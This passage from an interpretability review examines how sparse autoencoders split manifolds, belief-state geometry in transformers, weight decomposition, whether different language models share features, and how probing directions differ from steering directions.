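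On Llama, the researchers trained five types of autoencoder, with 64 to 256 active features and dictionaries 8 or 16 times as wide as the activations. They analysed only the autoencoders that explained at least 85% of the variation. For each manifold, they picked the most useful features one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well past the number of features needed for compact capture, so these dictionaries diluted the manifolds. For the manifold of years, most dictionaries had some features that tracked the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, and others that tracked the decade.

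The labels of such features can hide what they have in common. Goodfire found a curved set of activations for words that rhyme more or less closely with "-ore", running from "door" through "car" to "wire". The dictionary rebuilt this curve from 23 features, and none of their labels mentions sound. The labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", human evolutionary history, and the sides of triangles.

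Several of these labels resemble Gerasimov and colleagues' descriptions of unstable features, such as words that start with "Tor". Perhaps some unstable features are fragments of a manifold that describes how words sound. That would fit the finding that unstable features partly share a subspace across runs, but nobody seems to have checked.

### Finding which features belong together

The dictionary doesn't show which features cover the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues tried to infer this from when the features are active, using an Ising model. The model treats each feature as on or off and gives each pair a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to be on together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. Features that jointly capture a manifold should have positive couplings, while features that shatter it should have strongly negative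 ones. A group of strong couplings of either sign therefore suggests a shared manifold.

They tested this on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The couplings separated the three groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is, but cosine similarity between the features' directions did not. When they applied the method to a whole dictionary, it recovered the manifolds for temperature and colour and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

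This could help with a problem from the condensation experiment, where a dictionary split one shared variable, the first of 50 possible words, into many separate features. Those features are never on together, so their couplings should be strongly negative. But a test on nine features is very small, and Bhalla and colleagues consider the method an unreliable workaround until somebody designs a tool that looks for manifolds directly.

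They also suggest that manifolds explain why dictionaries disagree across seeds, since many sets of features can cover the same shape. That is plausible, but their main experiments don't compare seeds. The usual test of stability would give misleading results here. Two sets of three features can both capture the circle without any matches at a cosine threshold of 0.7, as dictionaries A and B did in the plane. With two sets of seven, each feature is always within 26 degrees of one in the other set, a cosine of 0.90, so every feature would match even if the sets divided the circle in different places. The test would therefore rate a dictionary that shatters the circle as more stable than one that captures it.

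The evidence that the data determine manifolds better than they determine dictionary features is indirect. Researchers can plot the days of the week without training a dictionary, so the shape doesn't depend on a dictionary's seed. But they have to choose the concept and write the prompt template first. A fairer comparison would train several dictionaries, group the features of each without labels, and check whether the groups rebuild the same shapes.

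### Each type of autoencoder assumes a geometry

The type of autoencoder also affects how a dictionary divides a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries separated the days of the week by angle, while L1 dictionaries separated them with straight boundaries. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), this happens because the encoder limits the shape of the region where a feature can be active. A feature can therefore match a concept only if the network's activations for that concept fit such a region, a relationship the paper calls a duality.

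In a standard or JumpReLU autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network stored temperatures along a straight line. No flat boundary could separate lukewarm from both cold and hot, so no feature could be active only for lukewarm. If the line bent into an arc, a flat boundary could separate the middle from both ends. The curved layouts that Bhalla and colleagues found may therefore make it easier for these autoencoders to learn narrow features.

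TopK keeps only the most active features for each input, so whether one feature is active depends on the others. This allows more flexible regions, but TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle, not just in distance from zero. It also keeps the same number of features for every input, which suits the data only if all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In one test, the clusters lay in a plane at different distances from the origin. They scored features with F1, a detection measure whose maximum is 1. The best standard and JumpReLU features scored 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but no more than about 0.5 for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. TopK features did fairly badly on both.

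In another test, five clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other types used more features for the larger clusters and mostly avoided the problem.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an autoencoder that activates features according to how close an activation is to a set of learned points and lets the number of active features vary. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. On the image network DINOv2, some of its features detected their classes perfectly, including tench (a kind of fish) and French horns. SpaDE also relies on an assumption, that concepts are separated by distance, and it sometimes split one cluster into two. The researchers present it as an example of fitting a tool to the data, not as the best autoencoder for every purpose.

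They suggest that mismatched assumptions may help explain why dictionaries are unstable, but their experiments measure which concepts a dictionary finds, not whether a dictionary trained from another seed finds them again. The results still weaken the evidence from seed stability, since two TopK dictionaries might agree partly because they share an assumption about angles, much as Dorrell showed that L1 dictionaries all have to break up hierarchies. Finding the same feature in dictionaries with different encoders would be better evidence that the activations determine it.

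### Belief states

Text often leaves a reader unsure about the facts behind it, and a good predictor has to keep track of the possibilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied how a transformer does this when researchers know exactly what produced the data. They used hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities is called a belief state, and the observer should update it after each token x:

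η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Here η is the old belief state and η′ the new one. The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the chance that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The 1 is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In one of their examples, a sequence repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer who doesn't know where the cycle started sees "01". The next bit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. An observer who instead sees "10" can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, so 0 and 1 are again equally likely. But the first observer is certain that the bit after that will be 0, while the second gives 0 only a 25% chance. A belief state can therefore contain more information than a prediction of the next token.

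With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern made of smaller copies of itself. The copies arise because each token's update maps the whole set of beliefs into a smaller, distorted version.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3. They then used linear regression to look for the belief states in its 64-dimensional activations, and found a plane in which the fractal appeared. When they shuffled the belief states so that each activation was paired with the wrong one, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle. For a second process, distances between activations in the fitted space tracked distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (R²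 = 0.31). The geometry for this second process appeared only when they combined the activations from all layers.

### From the fractal back to latent variables

Wentworth and Lorell wrote an explainer about the result, *Why Would Belief-States Have A Fractal Structure*, because they saw a possible way to discover latent variables. Shai and colleagues started with a known process and looked for its belief states. Wentworth and Lorell proposed doing the reverse, by searching the activations of a network trained on real data for sets that contain distorted copies of themselves. The pattern of copies would show how the network updates on evidence, and so which latent variables it uses to model the world. Nobody would have to name the variables in advance. This would be progress on the mind-first route, which lacks a way to learn the format in which networks store information.

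They acknowledged that the fractal was very noisy even in a toy network and that real networks have far more dimensions. A reader doubted that a network would have room for full probability distributions, and thought it might store only the most likely value and a measure of spread. One reply was that independent variables need much less room. Twenty independent variables with ten values each need 200 probabilities, compared with 10²⁰ for a table of every combination.

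If the observables are the past and future tokens, a belief state always mediates between them, because the past affects the best prediction of the future only through it. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, it therefore determines anything that the past and the future each reveal. But it is a natural latent only if it is also redundant, which requires that the future reveal it too. In the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit, a long stretch of either past or future shows the position in the cycle, so that position is very nearly a natural latent. In Mess3, observers generally remain unsure of the hidden state, and their exact probabilities depend on chance details of the past that can't be recovered from the future.

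Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the result to large language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen those 30 in training. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, while probes for shuffled beliefs failed. The models also used this information. Their predictions stayed about as good when the researchers replaced the relevant part of an activation with one for the correct belief, but became much worse when the replacement was for an unrelated belief. However, probes trained on one process predicted the beliefs of related processes better than they should have, so they were partly reading something more general than that process's belief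 state.

All of these experiments depended on knowing the hidden process. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search closer to what Wentworth and Lorell had in mind. The researchers grouped dictionary features from Gemma 2 9B and found 13 candidate groups whose activations seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Features that merely tile such a shape can look the same, so the researchers also tested whether an activation's position in the shape predicted anything that single features didn't. Three candidates clearly passed this test near the corners, and four passed it in the interior. The researchers describe this as preliminary evidence.

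*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that belief states also differ from manifolds. A manifold arranges the values of a concept, while belief geometry arranges probabilities over those values. If the months are evenly spaced around a circle, an even mixture of January and July falls at the centre, and so does an even mixture of April and October. The circle alone therefore can't distinguish these two states of uncertainty.

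In theory, the data determine belief states much better than they determine dictionary features. Two perfect predictors of the same process must distinguish the same pasts, whatever their random seeds. But the tokens don't always determine the hidden states. In Mess3, every state can emit every token and move to every state, so we can shift the corners of the triangle slightly and get a different hidden process that gives every sequence the same probability. A network's activations could therefore reveal the set of beliefs without identifying a unique set of hidden states.

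The network's design also affects the shape of its representations. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that transformers' intermediate representations form fractals related to, but distinct from, the ideal ones. Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so the advantage over dictionary features remains mostly theoretical.

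### Units in the weights

Activations exist only while a network processes an input, but its weights are always there. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the case for starting with the weights: if training writes a network's mechanisms into them, researchers should look for the mechanisms there. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) does so by breaking each weight matrix W into a sum of very simple matrices:

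W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the input along one direction, V, and writes the result along another, U. This makes it a step in a computation, unlike a dictionary feature, which is part of a result.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied an improved version of the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits the weights into pieces that must add up to the original weights, and the network should need only a few of them for any one token. Removing any combination of the others, completely or partly, should not change the output. During training, the method searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

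About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and each position in the text needed 205 of them on average. In one attention layer, a piece that responds to the word "it" works with another that responds to verbs such as "is". A different pair works across several attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) to make each token attend to the tokens just before it. That pair is active on nearly every token, so reading the passages that activate it would reveal very little. Smith thought a list of labelled concepts would miss this kind of unit.

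The decomposition is still inaccurate. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did after 8–12% of its training.

Feature splitting seems to be much less of a problem for this method. If it replaced one broad piece with ten narrow ones and marked only one as needed on each input, the output would have to stay correct whichever of the other nine were removed, including when none were. But with all ten present, they would together write too much to the output and spoil it. As predicted, when the researchers increased the number of available pieces from about 19,000 to 156,000, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In comparable dictionaries, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

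A second comparison is less convincing. In a dictionary of about 4,000 features, 57% had more than one match in a dictionary of about 32,000, whereas 2.7% of pieces had more than one match in a decomposition eight times larger. But pieces from different decompositions rarely resemble each other, so few could have had several matches.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared runs with different seeds by averaging the cosine similarity between each unit and its nearest neighbour in another run. They included transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input.

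| Units compared | Average similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| Directions that pieces write to | 0.48 |
| Directions that pieces read from | 0.52 |
| Whole pieces | 0.28 |
| Whole pieces before training | 0.01 |
| Transcoder features, trained to match each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Transcoder features, trained to match the network's final output | 0.44 |

By this measure, the data determine the pieces less well than the features of ordinary transcoders. Part of the difference comes from the training objective, since transcoders trained on the final output, like the pieces, did no better. Matching every layer's output probably leaves fewer equally good solutions than matching only the final output. So far, the data seem to determine how many pieces the network needs more reliably than which ones. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, because many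 may be equally faithful.

One researcher has noticed that this method resembles condensation. In an algorithmic version of condensation, a program prints observations from a collection of strings, and each string contributes to some of the observations. The program must print an observation correctly whenever it has all the strings that contribute to it, even if others are missing. If we replace the program with a network, the strings with pieces of its weights, and "contributes to" with "is needed for", we get something close to the rule about removing pieces. The match isn't exact, because retraining one piece can change which inputs need it, whereas in the theory a string's contributions are fixed.

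If the likeness were close enough, a condensation theorem might show that two good decompositions must agree. A proof sketch exists for the algorithmic version, but it assumes that a string is recoverable from only some of the observations it contributes to. The objective that Bushnaq and colleagues use has no term for this form of redundancy, so the proof doesn't apply to their pieces, and the low agreement between seeds isn't evidence against the proof.

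## Do different networks learn the same features?

Wentworth's convergence claim is about different learners, so dictionaries trained on a single network can't confirm or refute it. A feature could reappear in every dictionary for GPT-2 because of a quirk of GPT-2, such as its dominant direction, and exist in no other network. A quirk of one network can't explain a feature that appears in networks with different starting weights, architectures and developers.

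Two dictionaries trained on the same network with different random seeds often disagree, so dictionaries trained on two different networks will probably disagree somewhat even if the networks represent the same concepts. The agreement between dictionaries from one network is therefore a fairer baseline than perfect agreement.

### The history of the claim

Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) traces it to *Zoom In*, a 2020 article on image networks by Olah and colleagues. Many neurons in these networks turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, so researchers increasingly compared the features of sparse autoencoders instead.

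Bricken and colleagues found similar features in small language models trained separately. In 2024, Lan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues matched features between dictionaries from larger models by how closely the features' activity correlated. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note that this kind of matching pairs only a minority of features and needs models that split text into tokens the same way.

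Also in 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks with different designs, training data and even media (text or images) are converging on a shared representation of the world, and that better models are more alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) reviews later work on the hypothesis. The trend towards greater similarity was clear when measured by whether two networks give an item the same nearest neighbours, but very weak when measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items. In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that the trend in CKA and some other measures disappeared once they controlled for the networks' width and depth. They proposed that networks share only local neighbourhoods, not the overall geometry.

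None of these measures shows whether two networks share a particular feature. They can also give low scores to networks that share every feature.

### How superposition can hide agreement

Two networks that each fit the same features into fewer dimensions than there are features may arrange them differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, give a simple example. Suppose networks A and B represent the same features, but each neuron in A responds to one feature, while each neuron in B responds equally to three. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a neuron in B has a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58, with its best match in A. If A's neurons instead combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while B's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best matches have a correlation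 of 0.5.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out the effect on measures that compare whole activations. They write an activation as y = Az, where z lists the strengths of n features and each column of A is one feature's direction in m dimensions. If the features are again uncorrelated and vary equally, the CKA score of networks a and b is approximately

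CKA ≈ Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) · Tr(G_b²)), where G = AᵀA

G contains the overlap between each pair of feature directions, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The strengths z have dropped out, so the score depends on how the networks arrange their features. If both networks choose directions at random from a normal distribution, the score is about m/(m + n + 1). Two networks that pack the same 1,000 features into 100 dimensions would therefore score only 0.09, while two networks with 500 dimensions and 1,000 features each would score 0.17 despite sharing only half their features. In simulations, Liu and colleagues also saw networks with fewer shared features score higher.

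Independent random directions are an extreme case, since trained networks may arrange their features in similar ways. Even so, a low score on raw activations is weak evidence against convergence. Under the formula, larger networks could also score as more alike without learning more similar features, because they compress their features less. This could explain the Platonic trend.

### Do sparse features agree better than raw activations?

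If superposition hides agreement between networks, their recovered features should match better than their neurons do. Longon and colleagues tested this on small networks that stored up to 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks with different seeds arranged their shared features differently. With 16 or 32 neurons, dictionary features matched across seeds much better than neurons did. With 8, they matched worse, probably because the two networks had kept different features.

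The results for larger image networks were mixed. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers, using different seeds within each pair. Dictionary features matched better than neurons at both layers of the transformer and at a late layer of ResNet50, but worse at ResNet50's intermediate layer. One network's dictionary features also generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting one network's dictionary features from the other's usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons. The researchers suspect this is because the errors of the two autoencoders add up.

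They also used the networks to predict activity in people's visual cortex. Replacing neurons with dictionary features improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. This is a little evidence about human brains, which the natural abstraction hypothesis also covers. However, better prediction doesn't show that any single feature has a counterpart in the brain.

Liu and colleagues found a similar improvement for most pairs of layers in two image networks, DINO and CLIP. But they trained the two dictionaries jointly, so each network's features had to help reconstruct the other's activations. Some of the improvement may come from that requirement, and some from the dictionaries having twice as many dimensions as the activations.

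Bangachev and colleagues trained their dictionaries separately and compared 30 representations from text, image and mixed models, using captioned photographs. For each item in a sample of 1,000, they found the ten nearest neighbours in two representations and counted how many matched. Unrelated representations would share about 1% of neighbours. Dictionary features usually gave more overlap than raw activations, especially between text and image models. Most exceptions were pairs of models that handled the same medium.

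They also matched the features one to one and compared the correlation with the one they got after shuffling the items. The unshuffled correlation was thousands of standard deviations higher. That rules out chance, but with so much data even a weak relationship would be many standard deviations from zero.

Sparsity may not be the only reason for the better agreement. Bangachev and colleagues also discarded features active on more than 10% of items. Subtracting the average activation and rescaling made every pair of models more alike too. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, found something similar within single models, on tasks such as matching a theorem to its equivalent in another formal language. Dictionary scores did worse than raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons until the researchers gave more weight to rare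 features. With that weighting, the dictionary scores did better than raw activations on almost every task, while a random dictionary with the same weighting did worse on every task. Learned features evidently help, but mainly once a method discounts those active on nearly everything.

### Two ways to compare dictionaries

Researchers compare features from two networks by running both networks on the same text and comparing when the features are active. They can't use the cosine similarity of the features' directions, because the networks' activations may have different numbers of dimensions and don't share axes. The models may also split text differently. For example, one may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". To handle this, Ognev and colleagues extend each model's stretch of tokens until all the stretches spell the same text, then take the activations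 at the end of each stretch.

One way to compare networks' features is to train a separate dictionary for each network and match the features afterwards. The training doesn't reward agreement, but because dictionaries are unstable, the networks look less alike than they are. The other way is to train one dictionary for several networks, which avoids matching but may create some of the agreement that the researcher wants to measure.

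### One dictionary for four language models

SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues published in September 2026, takes the second approach. They used four language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters each: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.2, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and Google's Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share a numbered list of 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time.

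Half of the training steps use the models' combined scores to select the 128 active features. The other half use the scores of one model, picked at random, to select the features for all of them. The loss trains each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activations, both from that model's scores and from the other models' scores.

The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variation in the activations on average, compared with 83% for dictionaries trained separately for each model. One set of features therefore describes all four models almost as well as four separate sets do.

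Ognev and colleagues then let each model choose its features alone, and measured how closely a feature's scores in one model correlated with its scores in another. The table shows the median correlations, with baselines:

| What they compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Features shuffled among others of similar frequency | about 0 |
| Single numbers in the raw activations, best match across models | 0.14 |
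| Separate dictionaries for different models, best match | 0.43 |
| Separate dictionaries for one model, different seeds, best match | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE features | 0.79 |

The figure for different seeds comes from one pair of dictionaries, both for Qwen3. If it is typical, seeds explain only part of the disagreement between separate dictionaries for different models. The rest could arise because the models represent different things, or because they represent the same things with different strengths and overlaps, which leads each autoencoder to divide them up differently. The success of the shared dictionary favours the second explanation, but only to the extent that its training didn't create the agreement.

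### How much agreement does the training build in?

Results from an earlier method, SPARC, show how misleading it can be to select features jointly across models. When Ognev and colleagues trained SPARC on the same four models, the median correlation was 0.94 with joint selection but zero when features were selected separately for each model. About 7,600 heavily used features still matched across models, but the rest of SPARC's dictionary did not. In the same comparison, SharedSAE's median correlation fell only from 0.90 to 0.79.

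The rest of SharedSAE's training also encourages agreement. In an earlier and smaller experiment, removing the reward for reconstructing other models' activations lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The models still shared their choice of features during training, so this doesn't show how much agreement would remain without any such pressure. Only the comparison between separate dictionaries, which gave 0.43, was free of that pressure.

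Adding a model later provides a better test. Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and then fitted an encoder and decoder for the fourth, which therefore had no influence on which features the dictionary contained. Averaged over the four choices of new model, the median correlation was again 0.79, and the reconstructions explained 98% as much variation as a dedicated dictionary did. But the new encoder was trained to fit features learned from the other models, so this agreement isn't fully independent either.

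In another version, the new model had no encoder, and a linear decoder predicted its activations from features that the other models had computed. For Gemma, this explained 80% as much variation as a dedicated dictionary. The features weren't fitted to the new model, so this is good evidence that the networks share most of the information. It is weaker evidence that they divide the information into the same features, since the decoder could combine many features to predict one direction.

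### The universal adapter

In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (August 2026), Kim, Mun and Han first translated the models' activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions, instead of training one dictionary on four sets of activations. Each model has a linear adapter into the space and another out of it, and all the models share two small networks. The training rewards accurate translation between models and pulls activations for the same text together.

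Their source models were versions of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. They trained one dictionary of 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time, on translated activations from all four. They then compared which features were active when different models processed the same text, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either.

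The average overlap between pairs of source models was 0.59 to 0.61. At an overlap of 0.6, about 24 of the 32 active features were the same. Pairs that included OLMo, which Kim and colleagues had not used to train either the common space or the dictionary, scored 0.60 to 0.61.

The estimate of about 0.001 for random overlap is probably too low, because some features are active much more often than others and will coincide more by chance. In the SharedSAE study, two random sets of 128 features would have 0.5 in common on average if every feature were equally frequent, but shuffling features among others of similar frequency left about 3 in common across all four models. Even if the 0.001 baseline were several times higher, it would still be far below 0.6.

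The bigger problem is that the adapters had already made the activations similar before the dictionary was applied. If two models' translated activations are nearly identical, almost any fixed set of features will respond to them in nearly the same way. A dictionary of random directions might also have a high overlap, and comparing it with the learned dictionary would show whether the learned features add anything. The result for OLMo has the same weakness, because its adapter learned to match the average of the four source models. The overlap therefore shows that linear adapters can align these models' activations, but it gives little evidence about whether separate dictionaries would find the same features.

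Kim and colleagues also chose models whose activations were easy to align. For each of nine candidates, they fitted a linear map from its activations to Llama's, then checked how often the mapped activation's nearest match among 4,096 options was Llama's activation for the same text. The match was correct at least 98% of the time for four candidates and less than 5% of the time for the other five, which included versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

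These failures don't necessarily mean that the five models have different features. The Gemma model that failed was a larger version of the one used successfully in SharedSAE, though the two studies used activations from different layers. In the SharedSAE study, Gemma's activations were on a very different scale from the other models', and Ognev and colleagues had to correct for this to stop Gemma from dominating the choice of features. A linear map might fail for a similar reason, but the adapter study doesn't establish why it failed.

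### Networks with a different design

The language models discussed so far are all transformers, which can attend to every earlier token. A state-space model instead compresses the earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. If both kinds of model learn the same features, the transformer architecture can't be the reason.

In September 2026, Nagaraj and colleagues compared the state-space model Mamba-130m with the transformer Pythia-70m. They used a dictionary of 12,288 features for Mamba and one of 32,768 for Pythia, and recorded when each feature was active over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard overlap. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features aligned strongly with a Pythia feature.

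That figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because "strongly" means an overlap above 0.35. The researchers chose this threshold after seeing the scores, which all lay between 0.23 and 0.41. If two features are active equally often, an overlap of 0.41 means that each is active on only 58% of the tokens that activate the other, so even the best match in the study may be rather poor.

The study also has no baseline for unrelated features, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The right baseline depends on how often the features are active. Two unrelated features would have an expected overlap of 0.0005 if each were active on 0.1% of tokens, and 0.35 if each were active on slightly more than half of all tokens. Pythia's larger dictionary also gives each Mamba feature more chances of a match.

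Only three Mamba features fell below the threshold. One marked the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another marked slashes in web addresses. The third responded to several things, including table timestamps, slashes and the hyphen in "K-12". Its closest Pythia feature responded only to line breaks after timestamps in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated bits of formatting. Mamba's smaller dictionary could have the same effect, and three features are too few to establish a pattern.

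SharedSAE provides better evidence on whether networks with different designs learn the same features. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary without any hybrid models, froze it, and then added Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid in which three of every four blocks use linear attention. The new model's features had a median correlation of 0.78 with those of the original models, and explained 97% as much variation as a dedicated dictionary. However, the remaining blocks still use ordinary attention, and this test has the same built-in pressure as the others.

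### Which features do networks share?

Different networks seem to represent common concepts more similarly than rare ones. Bangachev and colleagues compared how language models and text-embedding models represent single English words, and found more agreement for frequent words. As words got rarer, disagreement grew roughly in line with 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. The error of an average shrinks at the same rate as a sample grows, so the networks may have had too few examples to learn rare words precisely. The pattern persisted when the researchers used only single-token words or only one part of speech.

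SharedSAE shows a similar pattern. About 3% of its features had correlations near zero, and these activated much less often than the features that agreed well. Some rare features still agreed. In an earlier version of the dictionary, a feature for the word "free" was active on only 50 of 100,000 tokens, but its 15 strongest activations were at the same places in the text for all four models.

Shared features can concern phrases, grammar and topics as well as single words. Ognev and colleagues had descriptions written separately for each model's version of 90 features, and for 88 of them all four descriptions named the same concept. Of the 90, 24 concerned particular words, 51 concerned phrases or grammar, and 15 concerned topics or broader patterns of discourse. The researchers had preselected features that were widely used and agreed well, so 88 out of 90 is not an estimate for the whole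 dictionary.

They also searched for 13 families of concepts that earlier interpretability work had reported. Most candidates failed, either because some models didn't respond or because the feature followed a related topic instead of the concept. The ones that passed included features for praise, negative emotion, hedged claims and hypothetical statements. The praise feature responded to both English and French test sentences.

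Very few features seemed specific to one model. Of the features that at least one model used on 0.1% of tokens or more, 79% were used that often by all four models and 8% by only one. Many of that 8% were borderline cases. Ognev and colleagues examined 66 that showed little or no correlation across models, and found that 41 responded to the same text in other models, but too weakly to be selected there. Only 24 responded in just one model, which was Gemma for 21 of them.

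This probably underestimates how much the models differ. A shared dictionary has a limited number of features, and training favours those that help reconstruct several models' activations over those that help with only one. Concepts found in only one model may be in the part of its activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

Features matched across models are also less similar in what they do than in when they are active. Ognev and colleagues added a feature's direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose probability it raised most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. The comparison required identical text, so it overstated the difference. A feature for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen3, which counted as a complete mismatch. But features for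 fragments of words promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model, so translation can't account for all of the difference.

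## Can probes and text descriptions find the concepts people already have?

Networks can share a feature that no person would recognise, so agreement between networks doesn't show that researchers can find human concepts in them. Researchers can look for a human concept directly by labelling examples of it and training a probe.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and testing those by intervening on the network, because an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. A linear probe's success does show that the network represents the concept in a form that is easy to read, which the theorem about natural latents doesn't guarantee.

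### Reading a concept and changing it

Under the linear representation hypothesis, one direction serves both to measure a concept and to change the network's behaviour, but the best direction for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. A true statement raises the first number by 1, and the length of the text adds the same random amount to both. On average, true and false statements differ only in the first number, so the mean difference is (1, 0). The first number alone doesn't reliably identify true statements, because length also affects it. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the effect of length and identifies true statements perfectly, so the best probe is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the mean difference. Adding (1, 0) to a false statement's activation turns it into a true one's, while adding (1, −1) also lowers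 the second number, which doesn't depend on truth.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, Σ is the covariance of activations within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the mean difference. A small λ corrects for other sources of variation, as (1, −1) does for length.

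They tested two concepts, truthful answers and positive reviews, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. To compare steering directions fairly, they set the strength of each so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

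The best probes scored 0.96–0.98, while the mean difference scored 0.60–0.89. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two did about equally well, and a direction between them did 27–56% better than the mean difference, the usual choice. This gain disappeared in two of the three models when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering.

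The phrase "the truth direction" is therefore misleading. A dictionary feature already has separate directions for reading (the encoder direction) and writing (the decoder direction). To check whether a probe and a dictionary feature agree, researchers should compare the probe with the encoder direction and the mean difference with the decoder direction.

### Do probe directions stay the same?

Unlike a dictionary, a linear probe trained with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given set of examples. Retraining it from another random start should therefore make little difference, but the choice of examples can matter much more.

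*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained each of its probes on 32 pairs of examples in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The 64 activations span at most 64 dimensions, which leaves at least 1,984 dimensions orthogonal to all of them. Adding any direction from those dimensions to a probe would not change its training scores. The penalty used in training rules out these additions, but a different set of 64 examples would produce a different solution. The paper therefore warns that a probe's accuracy may be reliable while its direction is noisy.

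To test for noise, the paper draws 32 pairs at random from the original 32, with repeats allowed, and retrains the probe. It does this 200 times and counts a direction as stable if the average cosine similarity with the original is above 0.8. The test is lenient because the resampled sets reuse most of the same examples. By a rough calculation for mean differences, pure noise would score about 0.71, and a direction that scores 0.8 would have a cosine of only about 0.44 with one from an independent set of examples.

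Many reports on stability give only the accuracy of probes, not their directions. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained probes for syntax with three seeds on seven models. Accuracy ranged from 0.979 to 1 on Qwen3-14B and from 0.479 to 0.625 on the base version of Gemma 4 E4B. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that the test set had 48 examples. If so, even Gemma's range is a difference of only seven examples.

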